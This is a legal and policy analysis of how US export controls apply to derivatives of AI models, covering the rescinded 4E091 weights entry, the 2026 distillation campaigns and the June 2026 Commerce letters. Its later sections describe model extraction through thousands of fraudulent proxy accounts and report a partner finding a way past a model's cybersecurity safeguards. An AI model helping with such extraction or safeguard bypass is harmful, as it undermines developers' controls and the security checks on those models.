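A quantized copy is the easiest case because nearly all its value would still come from the parent. Even if rounding the weights abroad made a new foreign item, that item would fail the percentage test. The argument that a change makes a new item matters more for fine-tuning. Under BIS's definition of technology, modifying the design of an existing item "creates a new item". But BIS's *Interpretations related to exports of technology and software* says that American software "does not lose its U.S.-origin" when someone incorporates it into foreign software, although the de minimis exclusion still applies. Akin Gump notes that the EAR define neither "U.S.-origin" nor "foreign-produced".

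Whether a fine-tuned model counts as a new item matters even while weights are EAR99. If a model fine-tuned in Singapore is still the American item, its owner may need a licence to send it to a company on BIS's Entity List of restricted recipients. If it is a new foreign item, its American content ordinarily counts as zero, because the percentage test does not take restrictions on recipients into account, and the owner would need no licence unless a direct product rule applied. Brief fine-tuning could then remove a restriction on who may receive American weights. BIS would presumably resist that conclusion for a trivial change, but the general text sets no threshold for how much a model must change to become a new item.

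An adapter contains none of the parent model's weights, so if its maker ships it alone, it has no American content to value. But the maker had to run the parent throughout training, which means the adapter fits the definition of a direct product fairly well. If the maker ships the parent with it, the parent needs its own authorisation and the adapter's status hardly matters.

Merged models raise another valuation problem. When a developer blends an expensive controlled model with a free one from another country, the rule depends on the market price of the controlled content, not its share of the merged weights. No one sells 30 per cent of a model's weight changes, so that price has to be invented.

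Distilled students are a harder case because we must first classify the model's answers. The EAR define software as a collection of programs, and they don't cover information that is neither software nor technology. Most of the billion tokens our distilling firm bought, such as summaries and explanations of school mathematics, are neither in any ordinary sense. Some answers are working programs, which are software. A few might contain technology for a controlled item, such as instructions for making a machine part.

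BIS might argue that the whole collection is technology because the firm used it to develop the student model. The EAR define development broadly, to include design data and the building and testing of prototypes. But technology means only information "necessary" for such work, and a student model can usually learn the same things from other text. The argument would also make a school textbook technology for developing any model trained on it. Just Security calls the application of export controls to model outputs "largely unaddressed". Whether access to a hosted model is an export is a separate question.

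The student also has to be an "immediate" product. The answers are the immediate product of running the parent, while the student comes one step later, from a training program that uses those answers. Akin Gump reasons that an item is not a direct product when its maker used intermediate foreign technology that is outside the EAR. That doesn't quite cover a student trained on answers from an American server, since those answers are American. Still, the words "immediate" and "directly" don't easily fit a model that someone trains months later on a file of text.

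The case for calling the student a direct product is stronger when the maker has the parent's weights and trains the student to match the parent's probabilities. The parent may then run at every step of the training, much as design software runs while an engineer lays out a chip. The chip can be a direct product of the software without containing any of it. Someone who queries a hosted model arguably uses it as a tool too, but much less directly.

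Incorporation is clearer if the student is software. Under the de minimis supplement, technology and source code used to design or produce foreign software are not incorporated in it. A student trained on answers would therefore, however much it learned, have no American content from its teacher.

Different rules apply if weights are technology. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called AI models "software programs" but put their weights under 4E091, where the E marks a technology entry. For technology, the percentage test covers foreign technology "commingled with or drawn from" US technology, and "drawn from" is broader than incorporation. The supplement's exclusion for items used in design mentions foreign commodities and software but not foreign technology. A firm relying on the percentage test for technology must also file a one-time report and wait thirty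 days for any objection. BIS dropped the report for software in 2008 but kept it for technology, partly because the value of technology was harder to calculate.

BIS's interpretations have even broader language for technology. American technology keeps its US origin when someone abroad redraws, uses or consults it, and later technical data that "is based on or utilizes" it is controlled like the original, unless the de minimis rule excludes it. Applied literally to weights, this would be close to full inheritance, but the sentence concerns data for designing, building, operating or maintaining plants and equipment, so it fits a copied blueprint much better than a language model. It also wouldn't make a student model controlled merely because its teacher is, since the student's maker may have used only answers that were never controlled technology.

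### Arms rules, Wassenaar and the European Union

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover weapons and military equipment, have no general percentage test. A controlled part remains controlled inside a civilian product unless the regulations make an exception. Lawyers call this the "see-through" rule. In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $15 million over exports that included airliners with a small gyroscope chip in a backup flight instrument. The chip also had uses in missile guidance, and the State Department treated it as a military item. Regulators later made an exception for such chips in civilian flight instruments.

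Under a similar rule for weights, the Singapore firm's contract checker would be controlled whether the firm had paid $2 million or $6 million. This would solve the pricing problem and suit weights much better, since a buyer may be able to extract them from the product. But control would spread through ordinary commercial software with no natural limit. Arms agreements also cover things made from American technical data. When a US company licenses a foreign firm to manufacture military equipment, the agreement must require US approval before the firm transfers what it makes to others. As in the nuclear agreements, the recipient accepts this control by contract.

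The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on common control lists for arms and dual-use goods, applies a narrower rule to technology. Under its General Technology Note, technology "required" for a listed item stays controlled even when it also applies to an unlisted one, but "required" covers only the portion peculiarly responsible for the item's controlled performance. This limit would be difficult to apply to a fine-tuned model. An engineer may be able to identify the relevant drawings for a machine tool, but identifying the weights responsible for a model's skill at a dangerous task is much harder.

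The European Union repeats the technology note in its dual-use regulation and adds a rule for components. An exporter should not defeat the controls by shipping an uncontrolled product whose "principal element" is a controlled component that someone could feasibly remove or use for other purposes. Officials weigh the component's quantity, value, technological know-how and any special circumstances. By analogy, the rule would clearly cover a cheap computer holding valuable weights, because someone could extract the weights by copying the file. Whether it covers the contract checker would be a matter of judgment. This makes the rule less predictable than a percentage test, but harder to evade by choosing a price. The rule applies when goods leave the Union, and the EU doesn't generally claim control over later sales between other countries.

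### The objection to American reach

Allies have long objected to the American approach. In June 1982 the Reagan administration barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign firms using American technology under licence, from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told companies to honour their contracts. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and that international law gave the United States no authority over people abroad merely because they had American goods or technology. Reagan lifted the ban that November.

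That objection applies more to some derivatives than to others. A quantized copy is still recognisably the American product, so American control over it is no more surprising than control over a resold machine. A distilled student model is the foreign firm's own, and if the firm trained it abroad on foreign hardware, its only American connection may be a set of answers the firm bought. If that connection is enough to justify control, a government could also claim authority over the work of a foreign engineer who learned from its textbooks.

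The United States defends its rules on national security grounds. International law lets a state regulate some foreign conduct directed against its security, and trade agreements have security exceptions. *Out of Control* accepts this argument for military products and for narrow lists of dangerous buyers, but finds it much weaker for rules that cover consumer goods and hundreds of companies. In one deal, Washington suspended an expansion of the rules to companies' affiliates while China halted export limits on rare earths. *Out of Control* takes this as evidence that the motive was partly economic. That seems a fair inference about the expansion, though governments also bargain with real security measures.

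On this reasoning, a rule that covers derivatives of a few demonstrably dangerous models would be easier to defend than one that covers every descendant of every American model. An objecting government would struggle to get a ruling either way. The United States no longer accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and it has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, so the losing side in a trade dispute can suspend a ruling indefinitely by appealing it.

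Foreign firms can respond more simply by no longer using American inputs. BIS acknowledged in 2008 that heavy compliance burdens encourage manufacturers to "design out" American content. A developer choosing between an American parent model and a nearly equal Chinese one may not want American conditions on everything it later builds. Inheritance therefore gives customers a reason to help the American model's rivals catch up.

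The chip rules partly defer to allies' own controls. BIS allows no de minimis exemption for certain advanced lithography equipment that will be used to make advanced chips, so any American content brings the equipment under US rules. It drops this zero threshold if the country that first exported the equipment also controls it. Japan added such equipment to its control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024. A similar arrangement for AI would leave export control of a derivative model to its maker's government, if that government was willing to impose it.

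## The 2025 US control on weights and how it counted a parent model's training

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the control list. The entry was a small part of a framework usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly limited exports of advanced chips. The Bureau answered many of these questions in notes to the entry, which set out how exporters should count the computation that went into a model. In some cases the count included the training of a different model, the parent. No company ever had to comply with 4E091, but its drafters had to decide what each kind of derivative inherits, and some of their decisions worked much better than others.

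### The threshold and the reasons for it

The entry covered the unpublished weights of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The 70-billion-weight parent in the earlier examples was trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold, so neither it nor its ordinary derivatives would have needed a licence under 4E091. A model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

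BIS wanted to control capability and used the number of training operations as a "reasonable proxy" for it. It cited research showing that, for a given architecture, models trained with more computation tend to perform better. The number is also convenient because developers set a computing budget before they start training. BIS accepted that better measures might appear and promised to consider them.

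The US government set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations for two reasons. First, a lower threshold would have achieved little, because foreign developers already offered models trained with less and companies already stored the weights of such models around the world. Second, government experts expected the next generation of models, trained with about 10²⁶ operations, to make it significantly easier to do things that threaten national security, such as developing biological weapons or mounting cyberattacks.

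BIS chose to control weights because the other parts of a model are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, while training new weights at this scale takes thousands of advanced chips. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards more easily. BIS was especially worried that weights could be copied. After a single leak, a terrorist group might permanently have the model's full capabilities, and officials would struggle to stop the weights from spreading further.

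A licence requirement applied worldwide, with a presumption that BIS would refuse applications. The main exceptions were for the United States and eighteen other places, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan but not Singapore. Companies headquartered there could receive controlled weights without an individual licence, and could store them in most other countries, if they met security conditions. Their foreign employees were exempt too, so a Brazilian engineer at an American company in Seattle could have worked with the weights without a licence.

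### Fine-tuned and quantized versions of a closed model

Suppose an American company uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a closed model, meaning one whose weights it has not published. A customer gets a licence for the weights and fine-tunes them with another 10²³ operations.

Technical Note 2 to the entry defined "operations" as those used in pre-training "and any subsequent training, such as fine-tuning". BIS counted them by the same rule of thumb as in the earlier examples, six operations per weight per token. Collecting and tidying the training data did not count. The fine-tuned model's total is therefore 3.001 × 10²⁶ operations, and 4E091 covers it as well as the parent.

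This amounts to full inheritance, although the note never mentions parents or descent. The count includes all of a model's training, not just what its latest developer added. Fine-tuning can only increase the total, so every unpublished fine-tuned version of a closed model above the threshold is also above it, regardless of how well the fine-tuning works or how much it changes the model.

Fine-tuning could also bring a model under control for the first time. A closed parent model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations was not controlled. If a firm fine-tuned it with another 6 × 10²⁴, the total would be 1.01 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold, and the firm would need a licence to export the new model even if it were nearly indistinguishable from its parent. Any numerical threshold treats some nearly identical models differently, but developers who fine-tune models repeatedly would run into this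 problem quite often.

A quantized copy keeps the parent's total of 3 × 10²⁶. In a note to the direct product rule for weights, section 734.9(l), BIS wrote that a foreign-made model in the entry includes one modified through "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". It did not repeat the point for American-made models. A lawyer could therefore argue that their quantized copies fall outside the entry, because it covered only values "learned during training" and the numbers in a quantized file come from rounding. But BIS is unlikely to have treated American-made models more leniently than foreign-made ones.

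### Students and the ten per cent line

Technical Note 3 of the entry could add a teacher model's training to a student model's total even if the student contained none of the teacher's weights. The student's developer would first calculate what share of the student's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model. Fine-tuned versions of a teacher and copies saved during its training counted as the same model.

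If the share was ten per cent or less, the developer added nothing. Above ten per cent, the developer added the operations that the teacher used to generate the data and, if the teacher's weights were unpublished, all the operations used to train the teacher.

Suppose a student takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, 30 per cent of them on unpublished text from the closed model above. Generating the text took 10²⁴. The total is

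2 × 10²⁵ + 10²⁴ + 3 × 10²⁶ = 3.21 × 10²⁶.

The entry covers the student, although its developer used only a fifth of the threshold. If just 8 per cent of the training had used the teacher's text, the total would have stayed at 2 × 10²⁵. The table gives the results for this student and several other models, assuming that nobody has published the derivative itself and that the exemption in Note 2, discussed below, does not apply.

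| Model | Operations counted | Did 4E091 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Student, 30% of training on the closed teacher's unpublished text | 3.21 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Same student, but only 8% | 2 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Same student at 30%, teacher's weights published | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Same student at 30%, text published | 2 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Closed model of 3 × 10²⁶, fine-tuned with 10²³ more | 3.001 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
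| Quantized copy of that closed model | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Published model of 9 × 10²⁵, trained with 2 × 10²⁵ more | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Published model of 9 × 10²⁵, trained with 4 × 10²⁵ more | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

In the preamble, where an agency gives its reasons for a rule, BIS did not explain Technical Note 3 or its ten per cent threshold. A fixed threshold has some merits. The web contains so much text written by AI models that developers cannot trace it all. The note would not have required them to, because it excluded published text, which anyone can read and pass on, and small amounts of unpublished text made no difference.

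The jump at the line is harder to defend. A student just above ten per cent has a total sixteen times that of one just below it, which has 2 × 10²⁵, but what a student learns does not jump at that point. BIS's evidence linked a model's performance to the computation used to train it, and a student absorbs some unknown fraction of what its teacher learned. The rule treats that fraction as one above the line, by adding all of the teacher's training, and as zero below it.

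The ten per cent threshold also missed the way of distilling a model that takes the least computation, which is to start from one that is already trained. Technical Note 2 defines the ten per cent as a share of all the student's training, including pre-training. Suppose a firm takes a 7-billion-weight model already trained on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, using 6.3 × 10²³ operations, and trains it on a billion tokens of the closed model's answers, using 4.2 × 10¹⁹. The answers account for about one part in 15,000 of the total, so the teacher's training does not count. The firm would need roughly 1.7 trillion tokens of answers to cross the threshold.

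If the firm instead started from random weights and trained only on the same billion tokens, the share would be 100 per cent and the total would exceed 3 × 10²⁶. A 7-billion-weight model trained on only a billion tokens is a poor one, yet the entry would have covered it and not the much better student.

The note is better suited to distillation within a company, which can generate trillions of tokens from its own flagship model and knows exactly how it trained that model. A laboratory might train a small model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of them on unpublished text from its flagship. Including the flagship's training, the small model's total would be just over 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so exporting it would need the same permission as exporting the flagship. In-house models like this would probably have made up most of the student models that 4E091 covered.

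An outside developer often could not have calculated the total, because companies with closed models rarely reveal how many operations they used in training, and BIS gave no method for estimating the number. Cloud companies had a similar problem. In a compliance notice called red flag 28, BIS warned them to ask about exports if they helped to train a 4E091 model for a customer headquartered outside the favoured countries. But a company renting out processors for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations would have no reason for suspicion unless the customer told it where the training text came from.

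The wording also left room for argument when a student had several closed teachers. The developer was to count only the most heavily trained one, but BIS applied the ten per cent line to "a single data-generation model" in one sentence and to data from "multiple models" in another. A student that used text from one closed teacher for 6 per cent of its training and text from another for a further 6 per cent would be over the line only if the two shares were added together.

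A simpler way to avoid the count was to publish the teacher's answers on an open website and then train on them. Under the note's wording, neither the computation used to generate the answers nor the teacher's training would count toward the new model's total. The note did not specify who had to publish the text or how long before training. BIS might still have called this a sham, and the teacher's owner might have sued over its terms of service.

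### Models made from published weights

BIS did not control published weights. It knew of no published model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that, for now, the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. Small research groups use published models to study safety, and small companies build products on them, including some of the best translation software. BIS also recognised that these users need to fine-tune the models.

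Under Note 1, 4E091 did not cover a model derived from published weights unless its maker had added more training operations than the higher of two thresholds: 2.5 × 10²⁵, or 25 per cent of a number set by Note 2.

That number was an estimate of how many operations a developer would need to match the most advanced published model using the best published methods. Note 2 exempted every model trained with fewer operations. BIS reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. For the number, an exporter could rely on official guidance or on technical opinions from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. It could also ask BIS to classify the model.

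The number was meant to rise as better models appeared and never to fall because training became more efficient. Since the best published models had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, it would have exempted nothing at first. If it had later reached 4 × 10²⁶, it would have exempted the student with a total of 3.21 × 10²⁶ and raised the allowance in Note 1 to 10²⁶.

In the preamble, BIS described Note 2 as an exemption for models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The note itself compares training operations, which can be a poor measure of how powerful a distilled student is. A student with a closed teacher might have a total of 3.21 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly all of them from the teacher, and fail to qualify even though it is far worse than the best published model. A laboratory with secret, more efficient methods could also train a model better than any published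 one and stay under the note's limit. BIS noted that closed developers had such methods.

The allowance in Note 1 was easier to apply. Suppose a published model was trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations. If a company adds 2 × 10²⁵ and keeps the result private, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold but within the allowance, so the company needs no licence. If it adds 4 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.3 × 10²⁶ and the allowance no longer applies. The company could still avoid the control by publishing the new weights.

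As long as the Note 2 number was below 10²⁶, the allowance could matter only for published parents trained with more than 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A smaller parent could reach the threshold only with more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations of extra training, which would exceed the allowance.

In the preamble, BIS gave the allowance as 2 × 10²⁵, not the regulation's 2.5 × 10²⁵. The two figures give opposite answers for a model of 9 × 10²⁵ with another 2.2 × 10²⁵ of training. Only the regulation's text has legal force, so 2.5 × 10²⁵ would have prevailed. That figure also makes more sense because it is exactly a quarter of 10²⁶, which makes the fixed allowance and the 25 per cent allowance equal at the threshold. The preamble's figure looks like an error left over from an earlier draft.

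BIS thus applied different standards to models derived from closed and published parents. For a model derived from published weights, it considered how much training the new maker had added, which is sensible because anyone can already get the parent. For a derivative of a closed model, it counted all the training, including the parent's. The standards conflict when someone starts from published weights and then does more than ten per cent of the total training on a closed teacher's text. The teacher's training counts against the allowance if it belongs to the "additional" operations in Note 1. It probably does, since Technical Note 3 adds it to the operations for the whole entry, but BIS did not say so explicitly.

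### Foreign models and the chips that trained them

These calculations determined whether 4E091 covered a model. A model made abroad also had to be subject to the EAR, which depended on the processors used to make it. Section 734.9(l) applied if 4E091 covered the model and its maker had used chips or servers that were themselves subject to the EAR and on a list of advanced types. BIS treated this hardware as a major component of a "plant". The section applied regardless of the model's destination.

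Descent from a parent model could raise a model's training compute total, but it did not give BIS jurisdiction, so the parent's nationality did not matter. If a firm in Singapore trained the 3.21 × 10²⁶-operation student on listed processors, the student was under American control whether its closed teacher was American, French or Chinese. Section 734.9(l) did not apply if the firm used processors outside the EAR, even if all the teacher's text came from California.

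BIS justified this approach by arguing that nobody can perform more than 10²⁶ training operations without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. The argument works for parent models but poorly for derivatives, which take much less computation to make. The student's own training took a fifth of the threshold. Fine-tuning with 10²³ operations takes a three-thousandth of the computation used to train the parent, and quantizing takes hardly any. A developer might do any of these on older or non-American processors.

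BIS saw part of this problem. It explained that a controlled foreign-made model would stay controlled if somebody trained it further on unlisted equipment, and that it had included the note naming fine-tuning and quantization to make this clear. Without the note, a developer could have trained a model on controlled chips and then removed the control by briefly quantizing the model on other equipment. But the note concerned models that somebody had trained further or modified. A distilled student model is a new model, so its status would still have depended on the processors used for its own training.

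The note is also hard to apply when the parent model is American. Section 734.9(l) required production outside the United States, and an American company normally trains its leading model there. If a foreign firm fine-tuned the American weights on unlisted processors, BIS would have had to rely on its general rules, which leave it unclear whether the result is still the American item.

### Techniques the notes did not name

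BIS did not mention pruning, merging or adapters. The rule is fairly easy to apply to pruning, because removing weights does not reduce the number of operations already performed in training, and "other techniques" is broad enough to include it.

Merging is a harder case. Suppose two firms each fine-tune a closed parent model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and each adds 1.5 × 10²⁵. Each fine-tuned model totals 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and is not controlled. A third firm then merges the two models.

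- Counting only the longer of the two training histories gives 9.5 × 10²⁵, below the threshold.
- Counting the shared parent once and both rounds of fine-tuning gives 1.1 × 10²⁶, above it.
- Adding the two totals gives 1.9 × 10²⁶, which counts the parent twice.

BIS wrote in Technical Note 3 that no operation should count more than once, which rules out the last method. Of the remaining methods, the middle one seems the most natural reading, but the sentence about double counting appears in a passage on training data, and BIS may not have considered merging.

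The entry's wording slightly favours controlling an adapter as the weights of a heavily trained model. An adapter's values are learned during training, and the entry set no minimum quantity, so a small file could qualify. The adapter also works only as part of a model whose training took more than 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The argument against control is that an adapter alone is not an AI model in any useful sense.

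BIS imposed no new restrictions on using models through apps or programming interfaces, because it wanted foreign customers to benefit from advanced models while the weights stayed secure. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export, provided they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology.

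A foreign firm could therefore buy as many answers as the model's owner would sell it, and the control would apply only once the firm had trained a student model on them. By then the student model might be on a server in a country where BIS has no inspectors. Only the firm would know what share of the training used the answers, so applying Technical Note 3 depended almost entirely on the firm's honesty.

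### Rescission and removal

Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025, which was also the deadline for public comments. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and American partners and allies before the announcement.

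According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to "stymie American innovation", and promised a much simpler one. BIS was criticizing the whole framework, most of which rationed chips by country. The notes on weights could fairly be called complex too, though a simpler rule would have had to leave some derivatives unaddressed.

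The announcement removed nothing from the regulations. 4E091 stayed on the control list, unenforced, for another eighteen months, and companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore it. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, under a plan to rescind parts of the framework, and withdrew it in March.

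BIS formally removed the control on 19 November 2026, in a rule mainly about remote access to advanced chips. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists the entry, the direct product rule for weights, red flag 28 and the definition of "model weights" among the provisions removed. In its summary of the rule, BIS presented the removal as completing the May 2025 decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention weights.

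BIS kept the worldwide scope of its direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster. The chips that gave section 734.9(l) its foreign reach can therefore still be subject to US rules almost anywhere. But a model trained on them no longer comes under the EAR for that reason alone, except perhaps when a listed Huawei company is involved.

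## The case for controlling access and conduct instead of the derived model

4E091 would have applied to a distilled student model only after someone had trained it. The alternative is for the government to act earlier by limiting who may query a model, restricting the chips that foreign laboratories can use, and punishing firms that gain access by deception, without controlling the finished model.

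Controlling access and conduct relies on facts that someone can observe. A developer has records of its customers' accounts and payments, and a chip maker knows who first bought its chips. This approach also separates people who behaved well from people who did not. Suppose a foreign firm openly bought a billion tokens of a model's answers, under terms that allowed it to train on them. On this view, it may sell the resulting student model wherever it likes. If it instead collected those tokens through accounts under false names, the government can punish it for the deceit, however well the student model performs.

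### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026 three American developers disclosed that outsiders had been distilling their models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These exchanges broke Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions.

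MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of those exchanges, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. It mainly sought Claude's skill at coding and at using other software to carry out long tasks. Moonshot had similar interests. DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning and also used Claude as a "reward model", which scores another model's answers so that training can favour the better ones.

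OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had used third-party routers to hide their access. Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models, including one with 100,000 queries, according to Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*.

Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. A cap on each customer's queries would therefore have stopped little of this. Commercial proxy services supplied the accounts. One ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed the laboratories' queries with unrelated requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones appeared within hours. Whoever controls access has to work out which accounts belong together, which is much harder than counting queries.

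The campaigns also show why someone might prefer to control conduct rather than descent. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the three laboratories collected 16 billion tokens in total. That is about a thousandth of the text in a training run of 15 trillion tokens, far below the ten per cent at which 4E091 began to count a teacher's training. DeepSeek's use of Claude as a grader would have fitted that rule even less well, because a model trained this way learns from its own answers and gets only the scores from its teacher. A ban on fraudulent accounts covers both methods without requiring anyone to decide how much borrowed text makes one model the descendant of another.

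The White House responded on 23 April with a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. He promised that the government would share information with developers, help them coordinate their defences and develop good practice, and "explore a range of measures" to hold the distillers accountable. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged that the distillers could not replicate the American models' full capabilities. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue with their host governments and sent a formal complaint to Beijing.

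Uren thinks these steps are reasonable but will not stop the campaigns, because the United States took similar steps during two decades of Chinese intellectual-property theft, without much success. The accusations became more specific on 8 September, when a joint advisory from three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

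### The Chinese reply, and how much distillation explains

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander". Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University attributes the American campaign to "deeper U.S. unease over China's AI advances", especially its open-source models.

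The officials are right about the technique. Anthropic itself describes distillation as widely used and legitimate, and leading laboratories routinely distill their own models to make cheaper ones. The American complaint is about how the Chinese laboratories got the answers. Critics reply that American developers trained on text scraped from websites, perhaps often in breach of the sites' terms. Just Security concedes that this is awkward but points to the fake accounts and to the risk that the Chinese military will use what the laboratories extracted. Courts can also hold American companies liable for copyright infringement, while a lawsuit in California is little threat to a laboratory in China.

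People also disagree about how much difference the campaigns made. One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Just Security's own evidence fits the second view better. It cites the Brookings Institution's suggestion that distillation may "partly" explain how Chinese laboratories get close to American performance with far less computing power, and it acknowledges that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from any one campaign. Even a perfect ban on distillation would not stop the other methods Just Security describes, which include smuggling chips, renting foreign data centres and having engineers physically carry training data to Southeast Asia.

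### The June 2026 letters

The American government's most drastic attempt to control access to a model lasted eighteen days and, as far as anyone has explained it, had little to do with distillation. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to government bodies and selected companies, and Claude Fable 5, a version it had blocked from cybersecurity tasks, to the general public.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company now needed an individual licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Because the company could not reliably determine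 its users' nationalities, it switched both models off for everyone that night.

Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could give users a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic said the partner had found a narrow weakness in the safeguards and used it to find a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. A government official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the national security agencies had strengthened their defences (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

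Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to impose a licence requirement on a single company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the EAR, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

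The second ground is an odd basis for a rule that covers every foreigner in the world. Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick never specified which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown considers the worldwide scope unprecedented but accepts that the models' reported ability to attack computer systems gives the finding of risk some factual basis.

For the first ground, the statute prescribes an interagency and public-notice process. In a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked on 18 June whether Commerce had followed it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the administration's voluntary scheme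 for showing the government new models before release.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5, the weaker model, stayed blocked. Restricting the weaker model more tightly makes sense as a control on access, since Mythos was going to known organisations and Fable to anybody with an account, but it would be perverse as a control on what a model can do.

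Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how to release current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement.

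The passages that news outlets quoted from these letters don't mention fine-tuned, quantized or distilled versions. Lutnick named two models, and in the second letter he called them the "Covered Models" and kept the power to adjust the requirements on them, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Future models come up only in Anthropic's commitments to cooperate over releases. If Anthropic had lightly fine-tuned Fable 5 and renamed it, a lawyer could have argued either way about whether it still needed a licence. Lutnick listed both Fable and Mythos even though Fable was a version of Mythos. That is slight evidence that he did not expect control to pass automatically from one version to another, though a careful drafter would have named both anyway.

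The order also led to a lawsuit. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to strike it down. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

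### Whether using a model amounts to receiving it

Lutnick's order worked only if a foreigner receives an export by using a model. BIS had held the opposite in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take it as a sign that BIS lacked this authority. That inference is reasonable, although legislators sometimes pass a bill only to settle doubt about whether an agency already has a power.

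Commerce's most interesting argument would be that letting a person query a model is as good as handing it over, because a person who asks enough questions can distill the model, reproducing much of what it does. Harvard Law Review anticipates this argument and argues that existing rules weigh against it. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing. Most users of a model could distill it only in theory.

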